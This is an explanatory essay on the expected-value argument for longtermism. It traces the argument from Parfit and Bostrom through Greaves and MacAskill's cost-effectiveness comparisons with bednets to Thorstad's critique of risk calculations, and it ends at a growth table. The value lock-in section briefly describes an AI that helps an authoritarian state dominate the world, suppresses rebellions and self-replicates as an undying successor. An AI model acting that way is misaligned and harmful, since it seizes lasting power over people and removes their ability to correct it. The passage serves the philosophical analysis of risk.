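# The simple expected-value argument for longtermism: how its claims about extinction and value lock-in hold up

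## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders have in mind thousands, millions or billions of years, whereas ordinary long-term planning stops at a few decades. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the view to a general audience, rests it on three claims: future people count, there could be a very large number of them, and people alive now can make their lives go better. Krister Bykvist called these claims "innocent-looking" in a review of the book, and MacAskill does not think them particularly controversial.

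The argument moves from the three claims to a conclusion about priorities by multiplying a probability by a value. Suppose an action changes the probability of a very good or very bad long-run outcome by Δp, and V is the value at stake in that outcome. The action's expected value is then Δp × V. If the future could hold trillions of lives or more, V is so large that the product stays large even when Δp is tiny. Longtermists conclude that a very small reduction in the chance of human extinction, or in the chance that bad values become permanent, does more good in expectation than the best available ways of helping people alive today.

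### Expected value and Bostrom's sum

"In expectation" has a technical meaning here, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) explain in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* using a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. The ticket pays either £300 or nothing, so no buyer ever receives £3. The £3 is an average, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Someone who goes by expected value alone will pay up to £3 for the ticket.

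Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, applied the same rule to the whole human future in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that it can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life. At roughly a century per life, it comes to 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. Now take an action that lowers the chance of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸. The action is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives: a hundred million lives, from a change in probability far too small for anyone to notice. (David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, has since objected that the sum requires a cut in cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe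 over the whole billion years, and that this is much harder to achieve than an equal cut in the risk of a single century.)

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria while they sleep, as its benchmark. On the 2020 figures of GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities by cost-effectiveness, nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. At that price, saving a hundred million people, the value of Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk, would cost $400 billion. If a government could buy that reduction for $4 billion, its money would do a hundred times as much good as nets, at least by this way of counting. That is a margin of two orders of magnitude, or two factors of ten, over the bednet benchmark.

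### From Parfit's two wars to *What We Owe the Future*

Each part of the argument has its own history, and the part about the value at stake came first. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much bigger than the step from peace to 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

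Parfit thought that killing the last 1% of humanity would be a greater loss than killing the first 99%, even though the first 99% includes ninety-nine times as many people, because of what the last 1% would have gone on to do. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, puts that loss at trillions or more potential lives, together with everything humanity might still have achieved. Larry Temkin, another moral philosopher, makes the same point with a case that involves no violence. As Bramble (2023) retells it in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, a pill would give everyone now alive a wonderful life of 120 years, but there would be no later generations. Temkin thinks it would be terrible to take the pill, even if everyone who took it were better off.

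Parfit compared outcomes without multiplying them by probabilities. Bostrom added that step in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The article starts from total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the larger its sum of well-being. On that view, every year in which humanity fails to settle space wastes energy that could have sustained an immense number of happy lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speeding up technology, because the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny share of the total, while extinction loses all of it. By his reckoning, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, later authors mostly use the phrase for what is lost if expansion fails or goes wrong, rather than for the loss from delay.

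The argument concerns existential risk, a term Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper. It covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential. In his 2013 article, Bostrom added the calculation about 10¹⁶ lives and drew from it a rule of thumb he named Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

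Beckstead's doctoral thesis, from the same year, was the first book-length defence of the argument. Beckstead argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He adds that some actions open to humanity would shape the path of that future to a "not-ridiculously-small" degree, and he counts making the future one millionth better as large enough. If these premises hold, what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the path that our descendants will follow. Extinction has such weight in the argument, he explains, because an x% risk of losing everything takes x% off the expected value of the whole future.

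Anything that made the entire future better by some fraction would also matter for the same reason, so Beckstead widened the target from existential risk to what he calls trajectory changes. Curing a child's blindness brings a proximate benefit to the child. It may also speed up development a little, as Edison did with the light bulb, which somebody else would have invented later. A trajectory change alters where history goes, not just how fast it gets there. His examples include the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution, which could easily have come out differently and is now hard to amend. Beckstead professed no great confidence in his thesis and asked only that people take it more seriously than they do.

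Toby Ord brought the argument from journals and dissertations to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord had come to the subject from work on global poverty. According to The New York Review of Books, he advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank and founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to relieving suffering. His book added a survey of particular risks, natural and man-made, with a probability for each and a total of about one in six for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He also took up Parfit's 2011 claim that humanity lives at "the hinge of history" and will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. Philosophers now use the name "time of perils" for the hypothesis that risk is high today but will fall to a lasting low level.

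Greaves and MacAskill circulated the first version of their paper in 2019 and revised it in 2021. Earlier authors had said that the future matters enormously. Greaves and MacAskill added a comparison of estimates for asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and work on artificial intelligence with the figure for bednets, and argued that the conclusion holds under a range of moral views besides total utilitarianism. MacAskill's 2022 book defended a milder thesis for a much larger readership, and treated the values a civilisation ends up with as a concern alongside its survival.

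### Longtermism, strong longtermism and duty

The milder thesis is longtermism as defined in the opening paragraph. It holds that the long-run future is *a* key moral priority, one among several. Bramble says this definition makes the view sound "modest, even platitudinous". MacAskill allows that people may give extra weight to their contemporaries, both because of special ties and because they owe them something in return for benefits received. Strong longtermism leaves much less room for other priorities, since it holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today.

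Greaves and MacAskill make this precise with two claims. The first is that in the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends money it could put to any purpose, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts surprisingly late on their definition, say a hundred years after the decision. They judge an option by how much good it can be expected to do, given what the decision-maker can know at the time, so a sensible precaution against an asteroid still counts as valuable if the asteroid never comes. They don't deny that helping people now does a great deal of good, since they are only comparing near-future benefits with far-future ones.

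The argument so far concerns value, and a duty to act on it needs a separate argument. Beckstead deliberately left duty aside and asked only how good it is to shape the far future. Greaves and colleagues connect value to duty with a pair of cases. In the first, a child asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Fetching it might have the best consequences, but most people would not call it obligatory. In the second, the child is drowning, and wading in to save her is obligatory. The cases differ in how much is at stake compared with the sacrifice of getting wet. Greaves and colleagues conclude that an agent must take an action if its effects are far better than those of the alternatives and it requires comparatively little extra sacrifice. Thornley's *Summary* of the strong longtermism paper includes a further condition, that the action breaks no serious moral constraint.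 Because this principle derives the duty from a claim about value, this argument for the duty fails if that claim is false.

### Extinction and value lock-in

Most actions have no effects that anyone could predict a thousand years ahead, so longtermists need some reason to think that a few do. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that gusts of wind push around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. The hole represents a persistent state, which is a condition of the world that, once entered, will probably last for an extremely long time. If the world has not yet settled into such a state, an action now that shifts the odds between a better and a worse one has an effect that does not fade.

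Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Survival is persistent too, though less securely so.

The other relevant case is value lock-in, in which particular values, institutions or rulers become fixed for an extremely long time. Greaves and MacAskill describe one way this could happen. An authoritarian country becomes the first to build artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, and uses its lead to dominate the world. The machines put down every rebellion. Before dying, the leader hands power to an artificial successor that has the same goals, can copy itself without limit and does not age.

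A world like that might contain as many people as a free one, or more, which changes the meaning of V in the product. For extinction, V is the difference between a long future and none, while for lock-in it is the difference between two long futures and depends on how much they differ in quality.

### What the short form leaves unstated

MacAskill's three claims do not by themselves imply that the far future should take priority over the present. A person can accept all three and still give most of her money to malaria charities. In a plan for his thesis, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead acknowledged that the ranking depends heavily on further assumptions. Under what he called "risk-neutral aggregation", reducing existential risk becomes the top global priority. If the assumptions are relaxed significantly, the far future matters much less, and causes such as health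 in poor countries become more pressing. The simple expected-value argument needs at least five premises that its short form does not mention.

1. A chance is worth exactly its expected value. On this premise, which Beckstead calls risk neutrality, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of securing 10¹⁶ lives is precisely as good as saving 10⁸ lives for certain. Someone who accepts it and also sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be is committed to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny enough chance of a large enough good.

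2. Welfare adds up, across people and across periods of history. A civilisation that lasts twice as long at the same standard of living is twice as good, and the last of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives adds as much as the first. The date of a life makes no difference to its worth.

3. Creating a happy life is good in itself. Bramble calls this premise "the Heart" of longtermism, since preventing extinction mostly does not rescue people who would otherwise suffer; it brings about people who would otherwise never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and the absence of those people is then no loss to anybody. The premise also needs a companion, that future lives will on average be good ones.

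4. The effects last. Greaves and MacAskill call the contrary supposition the washing-out hypothesis: the expected difference that an action makes shrinks so quickly with time that its near-term effects dominate after all. Even a successful rescue from one danger may count for little if background risk is high, meaning the existential risk from all the sources and all the centuries that the action leaves untouched.

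5. Somebody can tell which way the action pushes. The symbol Δp stands for a change in a known direction, towards survival or towards better values. A person who cannot judge whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance is in the condition that philosophers call cluelessness, and has no sign to put in front of the number. Greaves and MacAskill do not suppose that most actions have foreseeable effects on the far future. They need only some that do.

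## Why does so short an argument look strong?

Much of the argument's force comes from the numbers Greaves and MacAskill use. At most steps they pick figures they consider too low, and in most of their calculations, efforts to improve the far future still have at least thousands of times the expected value of bednets. A version of their paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), alongside work by critics of longtermism. The figures that follow come from the June 2021 working paper.

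### From a definition to a ratio

The paper focuses mainly on axiological strong longtermism, which is a claim about value rather than duty. It holds that the options that are near-best overall are also near-best for the far future, and that they do much more good in the far future than in the near future. An option is near-best if its benefit is proportionally close to the largest available. "Much more" also refers to a ratio, and benefits are measured from a baseline in which the money or time is wasted.

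If options that are near-best overall are also near-best for the far future, a decision-maker can begin by comparing far-future effects alone. Near-future benefits still count towards an option's value under the 2021 definition. A critic's blog post about an earlier draft, *against longtermism*, describes the view as requiring people to ignore whatever happens in the first 100 to 1,000 years, which is too strong for that definition.

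To support the two clauses, Greaves and MacAskill first argue for a claim they call benefit ratio: the highest far-future benefit attainable without net harm to the near future is many times greater than the highest attainable near-future benefit. They prove in an appendix that the clause about larger benefits follows from this claim. The clause about near-best options also follows if we exclude options that do net harm in the near future.

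Suppose, for example, that the best thing a society can do for the near future is worth 1 unit, and some harmless option is worth 1,000 units to the far future. An option within 10% of the best overall must then be worth at least 900 units. At most 1 of those can come from the near future, so at least 899 come from the far future. If harmful options are excluded, 1,000 is the most anyone could achieve for the far future, so 899 is near-best there too.

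The argument uses bednets, at 0.025 lives saved per $100, as a benchmark for the most good that money can do in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill admit that a speculative project might do better in expectation, as might campaigns against factory farming, depending on how one compares animals with people. Open Philanthropy, a sister organisation of GiveWell, looked hard for better ways of helping people in the short term and struggled to find any. In one respect the benchmark favours the near future, since it assumes that nets would keep saving lives at the same price even if donors spent enormous sums on them. It excludes any effects that nets might have on later centuries.

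### How many lives lie ahead

The far-future side of the ratio requires an expected number of future people. The age of our species suggests that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years if natural causes were the only threat. Mammalian species typically last between half a million and six million years, mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. The paper uses figures from Toby Newberry, who turned benchmarks like these into six scenarios, some with digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) and some without.

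| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

An expected number also requires a probability for each scenario, but the scenarios differ so much in size that the largest one with any real probability determines the result. A 0.01% credence (degree of belief) that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives by itself. Pessimism has much less effect, since a 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the total.

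Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings must be at least 10²⁴, and they use this as their main estimate. They sympathise with the worry that their results would then depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also run the calculations with two smaller figures. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion credence in the biological Solar System scenario and no credence in digital minds or anything beyond the Solar System. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, excludes space settlement and digital minds altogether.

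Even the restricted estimate doesn't require confidence that humanity will last a million years. In his summary of the paper, Thornley reaches the same 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years at ten billion lives a century. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), all the recent defences of longtermism appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the future.

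### Why the effects might not fade

The size of the future matters to a decision only if the decision can affect that future. According to the washing-out hypothesis, it mostly can't, because the expected difference between options shrinks quickly with time. If the difference halved every ten years, about a thousandth of it would be left after a century, and all the differences from then on would add up to only 0.1% of the total. It would then hardly matter whether the future held 10¹⁴ people or 10⁴⁵.

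The washing-out hypothesis is about expected effects, and actual effects may not fade at all. A decision to go shopping can change which people are born for centuries afterwards. But nobody can foresee whether that will turn out for the better, and Greaves and MacAskill think that in such everyday cases the unforeseeable effects cancel out when we compare expected values. So they accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions, but deny that it is true of a society deciding how to spend its money. To show that it fails there, they need only one option whose expected effects last.

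Greaves and MacAskill answer the washing-out hypothesis by appealing to persistent states. Changing the odds between a better and a worse state has an effect that lasts as long as the states do. For extinction, this requires survival to be persistent too, because people who avert one catastrophe and die in another soon afterwards have gained little. Greaves and MacAskill support this claim with their own estimates of how long humanity can expect to last. Overestimating that duration would therefore damage the argument in two ways, by inflating the number of future lives and by weakening the answer to the washing-out hypothesis.

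### What $100 buys

Each of their cost-effectiveness figures comes from the same short formula:

lives per $100 = N × r × f × (100 ÷ C)

N is the expected number of future lives, r is the risk of extinction from some source, f is the fraction of that risk that a programme removes, and C is the programme's cost in dollars.

The past example is NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began in 1996. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of nearby asteroids at least one kilometre across. It had also tracked all those at least ten kilometres across in 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by a ten-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that people with advance warning could deflect the asteroid or stockpile food, lowering that risk by a twentieth. On these assumptions, every $100 spent on the survey cut extinction risk by at least 5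 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Finding the remaining large asteroids would be worse value for money. There is about a 1 in 150 million chance that one of them will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, and detecting them with near-certainty would cost up to $1.2 billion.

For pandemics, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" takes a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the next century from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk. For artificial intelligence, it assumes a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The $1 billion then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, that is an expected trillion lives saved for every $100.

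| Lives per $100 | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey (past) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Detecting the remaining asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Dividing each figure by 0.025 gives its margin over bednets.

| Margin over bednets | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
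|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey (past) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 | 2 |
| Detecting the remaining asteroids | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 12 | 0.0012 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 8 × 10⁹ | 8,000 | 0.8 |
| AI safety | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁷ | 4,000 |

On the main estimate, even the weakest option beats bednets by a factor of more than ten million. On the restricted estimate, most of that lead disappears. The Spaceguard Survey was twice as good as bednets, but nobody can fund it again, and detecting the remaining asteroids falls short of bednets by a factor of more than 800. Pandemic preparedness falls just short, and less cautious inputs would put it ahead. Greaves and MacAskill left out the highest of three risk estimates and took the geometric mean of the other two, which is lower than an ordinary average. Their cost estimate of $250 billion is also at the top of the expected range.

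On the restricted estimate, the forward-looking argument therefore depends on AI safety, which has the least data behind it of the four cases. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates of its cost-effectiveness. Their 0.1% risk is far below 5%, the median answer in two surveys, one of AI researchers and one of people at a conference on global catastrophes. They cite no survey for the claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred, which they offer as their own estimate. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that since many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, doubts about the main arguments for that risk may weaken the case for longtermism as a whole.

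However, the AI figure could be much too high and AI safety would still save more lives per dollar than nets. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to lower the probability of catastrophe by only 2.5 in a billion to match nets. Greaves and MacAskill describe beliefs on which the case fails. Someone could accept the restricted estimate, put the risk from AI at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, one twenty-fifth as many as nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable but concede that the issue is contentious.

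### Why defenders like a short argument

The argument's margin is so wide that its conclusion can hold even if the estimates are very wrong. On the main estimate, AI safety would still save forty times as many lives per dollar as bednets even if the risk from AI were a thousand times smaller than Greaves and MacAskill assume, money were a thousand times less effective against it, and the future held a million times fewer people. A longer argument with more delicate premises would give critics more to attack, but to defeat this one on its numbers, a critic would have to show that they are wrong by an enormous factor.

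It is also hard to argue that the expected number of future lives is small. To keep it below 10²⁴, a sceptic must assign a probability of less than one in a thousand to the biological Solar System scenario, less than one in a trillion to the biological Milky Way scenario, and less than one in 10²¹ to the digital Milky Way scenario. Greaves and MacAskill ask how surprised a person would be to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems, compared with winning the lottery. Both sides have trouble justifying such probabilities, since no evidence could show that one in a trillion is right for a galactic civilisation and one in a billion is wrong. This is a good reason to give the restricted estimate more attention than Greaves and MacAskill think it needs.

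In an online reply to a critic, Thornley uses these probabilities to answer the common complaint that longtermists claim to know too much about the distant future. He argues that people who deny longtermism are the ones who make strong claims about it. They have to be almost certain that humanity will not spread to the stars, or that capable people with billions of pounds could not lower extinction risk by even 0.00001%, or that billions more spent on research would not find anything worth doing. He adds that, on a standard view of how beliefs relate to bets, someone who gives a future of 10²⁴ people a probability below one in a billion should be willing to risk losing £1 billion if that future comes about in order to win £2 if it doesn't.

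Funding research is a fallback in case every existing project looks hopeless. Suppose nothing a society could fund today beats bednets, but something probably would with better information. Research could then have a very high expected value, provided that later governments and donors act on the results. A society could also save its money until a good opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill mention Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990 the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. A future government might raid such a fund, but even a 90% chance of that within a century is a risk of only about 2% a year, while real returns on risky investments averaged around 7% between 1870 and 2015. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the argument fails on the grounds that nothing can be done only if every option available now has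 a negligible effect and it is nearly certain that no better option will ever appear or be discovered.

In their earlier draft, Greaves and MacAskill said that people should be "predisposed towards believing" strong longtermism until some objection proves damning. That puts the burden of proof entirely on the critics, and Thornley's reply shows why this can seem fair. But a person can reject the conclusion without holding any of the near-certainties he lists. She may be quite sure that spending a few billion pounds would change the risk of extinction by much more than 0.00001%, but have no idea whether the risk would go up or down.

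### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Even if the calculations are right, they establish less than many longtermists believe. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) assume the standard argument holds and ask how much it supports. Its premises are that modern technology has raised existential risk to a worrying level, that society could do something about it, and that the stakes are enormous and lie almost entirely in the far future. These premises lead most directly to minimal longtermism, the view that it is extremely important, for the sake of the far future, that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology.

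Expansive longtermism goes further in three ways. It holds that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, that far-future effects determine which option is best in nearly every decision anyone makes, and that all this would remain true for decades even if the world spent more than half of its GDP on improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think this may be true, but they find the arguments for it much less robust and more speculative.

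Greaves and Tarsney are unconvinced that faster economic growth supports the claim that there are many ways to improve the far future. Even a small permanent improvement would add up over millions of years, but if welfare on Earth eventually levels off, faster growth only makes it level off sooner, and the gain is limited to the years before everyone would have reached that level anyway. They are more hopeful about long-term charitable funds and settling space, and very uncertain about attempts to improve values and institutions permanently. They point out that if targeted work on technological risks turned out to be the only way to improve the far future, it would be more informative to say so than to talk about the far future in general.

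The standard argument also covers few decisions. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to societies and to individuals who are choosing a charity or a career, because a person with less money can do proportionately less good in the near term as well as the long term. But a transport minister can't spend the roads budget on AI safety, and someone choosing breakfast has no comparable option for improving the long term.

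There may still be indirect effects. If a woman gives half of the money left in her bank account each month to pandemic prevention, an expensive breakfast reduces her donation and so slightly harms the far future. According to Greaves and Tarsney, the pleasure of the breakfast may well outweigh such a small effect if work on existential risk beats near-term benchmarks by only one or two orders of magnitude, but it might not if the margin is ten to fifteen. The AI case alone covers most of that range, with a margin of more than thirteen orders of magnitude on the main estimate and fewer than four on the restricted one.

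Every figure in the tables describes what a little extra money would achieve at or near the level of spending when the authors wrote. Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation focused on AI risk, was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument and are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of global GDP already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that minimal longtermism is compatible with a much earlier stopping point for such spending, perhaps 2% of world GDP.

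### Objections to inputs and objections to form

At the end of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill name what they consider its weakest points: the cost-effectiveness numbers, the treatment of cluelessness, and the possibility that expected value is too fanatical a guide when probabilities are tiny. Someone who doubts the cost-effectiveness numbers accepts the formula but disputes an input, such as the risk, the cost or the number of future people. To overturn the AI case, such an objection must remove more than thirteen orders of magnitude on the main estimate, more than seven on the low one and more than three on the restricted one. Three objections that each removed a factor of a hundred would together overturn the case on the restricted estimate, but not on the other two.

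Cluelessness and fanaticism raise a different problem because they challenge the form of the calculation. A wide margin may not protect the argument from them. If a project is slightly more likely to raise a risk than to lower it, its expected value is negative, and a larger future increases the expected harm.

The factors may also depend on one another. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, $1 billion would lower the risk by one in 100,000, but humanity will die out within a few generations anyway. In the second, the future holds 10²⁴ lives, but the money would achieve nothing. Averaging each factor separately gives 5 × 10²³ lives and a risk reduction of one in 200,000, and multiplying these averages gives a benefit worth 2.5 × 10¹⁸ lives. The true expected benefit to the far future is practically zero, because the money doesn't save a large future in either situation.

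There may not even be a finite average. If someone's credence in larger and larger futures falls more slowly than their size grows, the sum never settles on a finite number. Thornley answers a related objection, that expectations about the future are undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. He points out that a die can also land in infinitely many ways, depending for example on what somebody shouts while it is in the air, but its chance of showing a 1 is still one in six. This is a good reply to the claim that statements about the future can't have probabilities, but it doesn't show that the weighted sum over all possible futures is finite.

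Finally, the formula may lack a term, such as one for pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population counts for about as much as a single century without discounting. With ten billion people per century, N falls to about 10¹⁰, and AI safety saves 0.01 lives per $100, less than half as many as nets save. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument, but they reject any such rate, as nearly all moral philosophers do. Thornley defends them with the case of a villain who has hidden a time bomb in a school, where it will kill thirty children. It would be absurd to feel less horrified on learning that the bomb will go off in ten years rather than one.

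A steady risk of extinction from other causes discounts future years in the same way as time preference. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year whatever anyone does about AI, each later year counts for about 1% less than the year before, because there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. The school bomb example doesn't count against this kind of discount. Thornley agrees that it belongs in the calculation, and says that longtermists already include it and still reach the same conclusions. Whether those conclusions are justified depends on how high the background risk is and how long it stays there.

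## How much future value does lowering this century's extinction risk protect?

Most of the people in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates would live thousands or millions of years from now. Preventing extinction this century allows those people to exist only if humanity also survives all the centuries in between. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often leave this condition out of their calculations, and that including it lowers the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

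Thorstad grants his opponents that we should add up welfare as a total utilitarian would and rank actions by their expected value, so a reader can't reject his argument by pointing to a disagreement about ethics. He also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, which leaves out value lock-in.

### Bostrom's ten million centuries

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives depends on a 10⁻⁸ cut in cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad calculates what that cut would require. If per-century risk is always r, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, so cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

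Small risks compound over so many centuries. At 0.1% a century, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand centuries but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. At 20% a century, it has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty. An action that takes 10⁻⁸ off the cumulative risk must leave humanity with at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the full billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, the highest level that allows this is the solution of

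(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

which is r ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or a little under two in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, both in the working paper and in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, his blog series on the same subject. The difference doesn't affect his argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, about five orders of magnitude higher. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's tiny reduction is really an enormous one.

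Keeping risk so low would require cooperation between generations. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, a hundred thousand others must run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each generation has a motive to neglect safety, because it bears only a small part of the harm from extinction and has little power to monitor or punish later generations.

However, an action today doesn't have to make later centuries safe, as Toby Ord pointed out in the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. An action this century raises humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by Δ × q, where Δ is the cut in this century's risk and q is the chance of surviving all the remaining centuries. If q is one half, a cut of two in a hundred million is enough for Bostrom's argument. If every later century carries a risk of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, q is only 10⁻⁸, and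 the action would have to turn certain extinction this century into certain survival. Ord thinks very low risks are possible, since the nautilus and its relatives have lasted for about 500 million years. Bostrom's calculation doesn't include q, so we can't use it to work out how much an action would have to cut this century's risk.

### The Simple Model

Humanity might also last for much less than a billion years, and those shorter futures have value too. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) takes them into account with what he calls the Simple Model, which comes from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and extinction ends all value. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world is therefore

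v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the world is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. Risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so humanity has an extra chance of survival equal to fr. If it survives, it gets this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The value of the action is

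fr × v/r = fv

The two r's cancel, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. A higher risk makes the action more likely to prevent a catastrophe but proportionally shortens the future it saves. Even an action that eliminated all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one more century.

It may be fairer to compare cuts in percentage points, since going from 20% to 10% could be much harder than going from 2% to 1%. If f is now the amount subtracted from the risk, humanity's chance of survival rises by f, and the action is worth fv/r. The action is therefore worth less when r is higher. For example, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times as much if r is 0.2% as it is if r is 20%. This is awkward for longtermists who cite high estimates of risk to show how urgent their work is. Ord, who puts the risk at one in six, says he made broadly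 the same point in *The Precipice*.

With a billion people alive at a time, v is 10⁹ lives. If r is 20%, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives in expectation, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's calculation.

Even so, a single century is worth a lot. If it holds ten billion lives and bed nets save a life for $4,000, eliminating this century's risk is worth $40 trillion, and removing 1% of it is worth $400 billion. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk could be quite valuable at present levels of spending, but denies that it is astronomically valuable, at least for someone who thinks that risk is high and will stay high. He adds that opponents of longtermism who share that view may not need pure time preference, since a risk of 20% a century already discounts the future by about 0.22% a year.

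### If later centuries are better or safer

The Simple Model may undervalue the future by assuming that all centuries are equally good. Later centuries could have more people, with longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* therefore includes versions of the model in which the Nth century from now is N times as valuable as the present one (linear growth), N² times as valuable (quadratic growth) or N³ times as valuable (cubic growth). Cubic growth is roughly what we would expect if humanity spread through space in all directions at a constant speed.

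Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv/r if the value of each century grows linearly, fv(2 − r)/r² if it grows quadratically and fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ if it grows cubically. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in that risk.

| Value of removing 10% of this century's risk | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
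| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 × 10⁶v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 7.5 × 10⁷v | 7.5 × 10¹⁰v |

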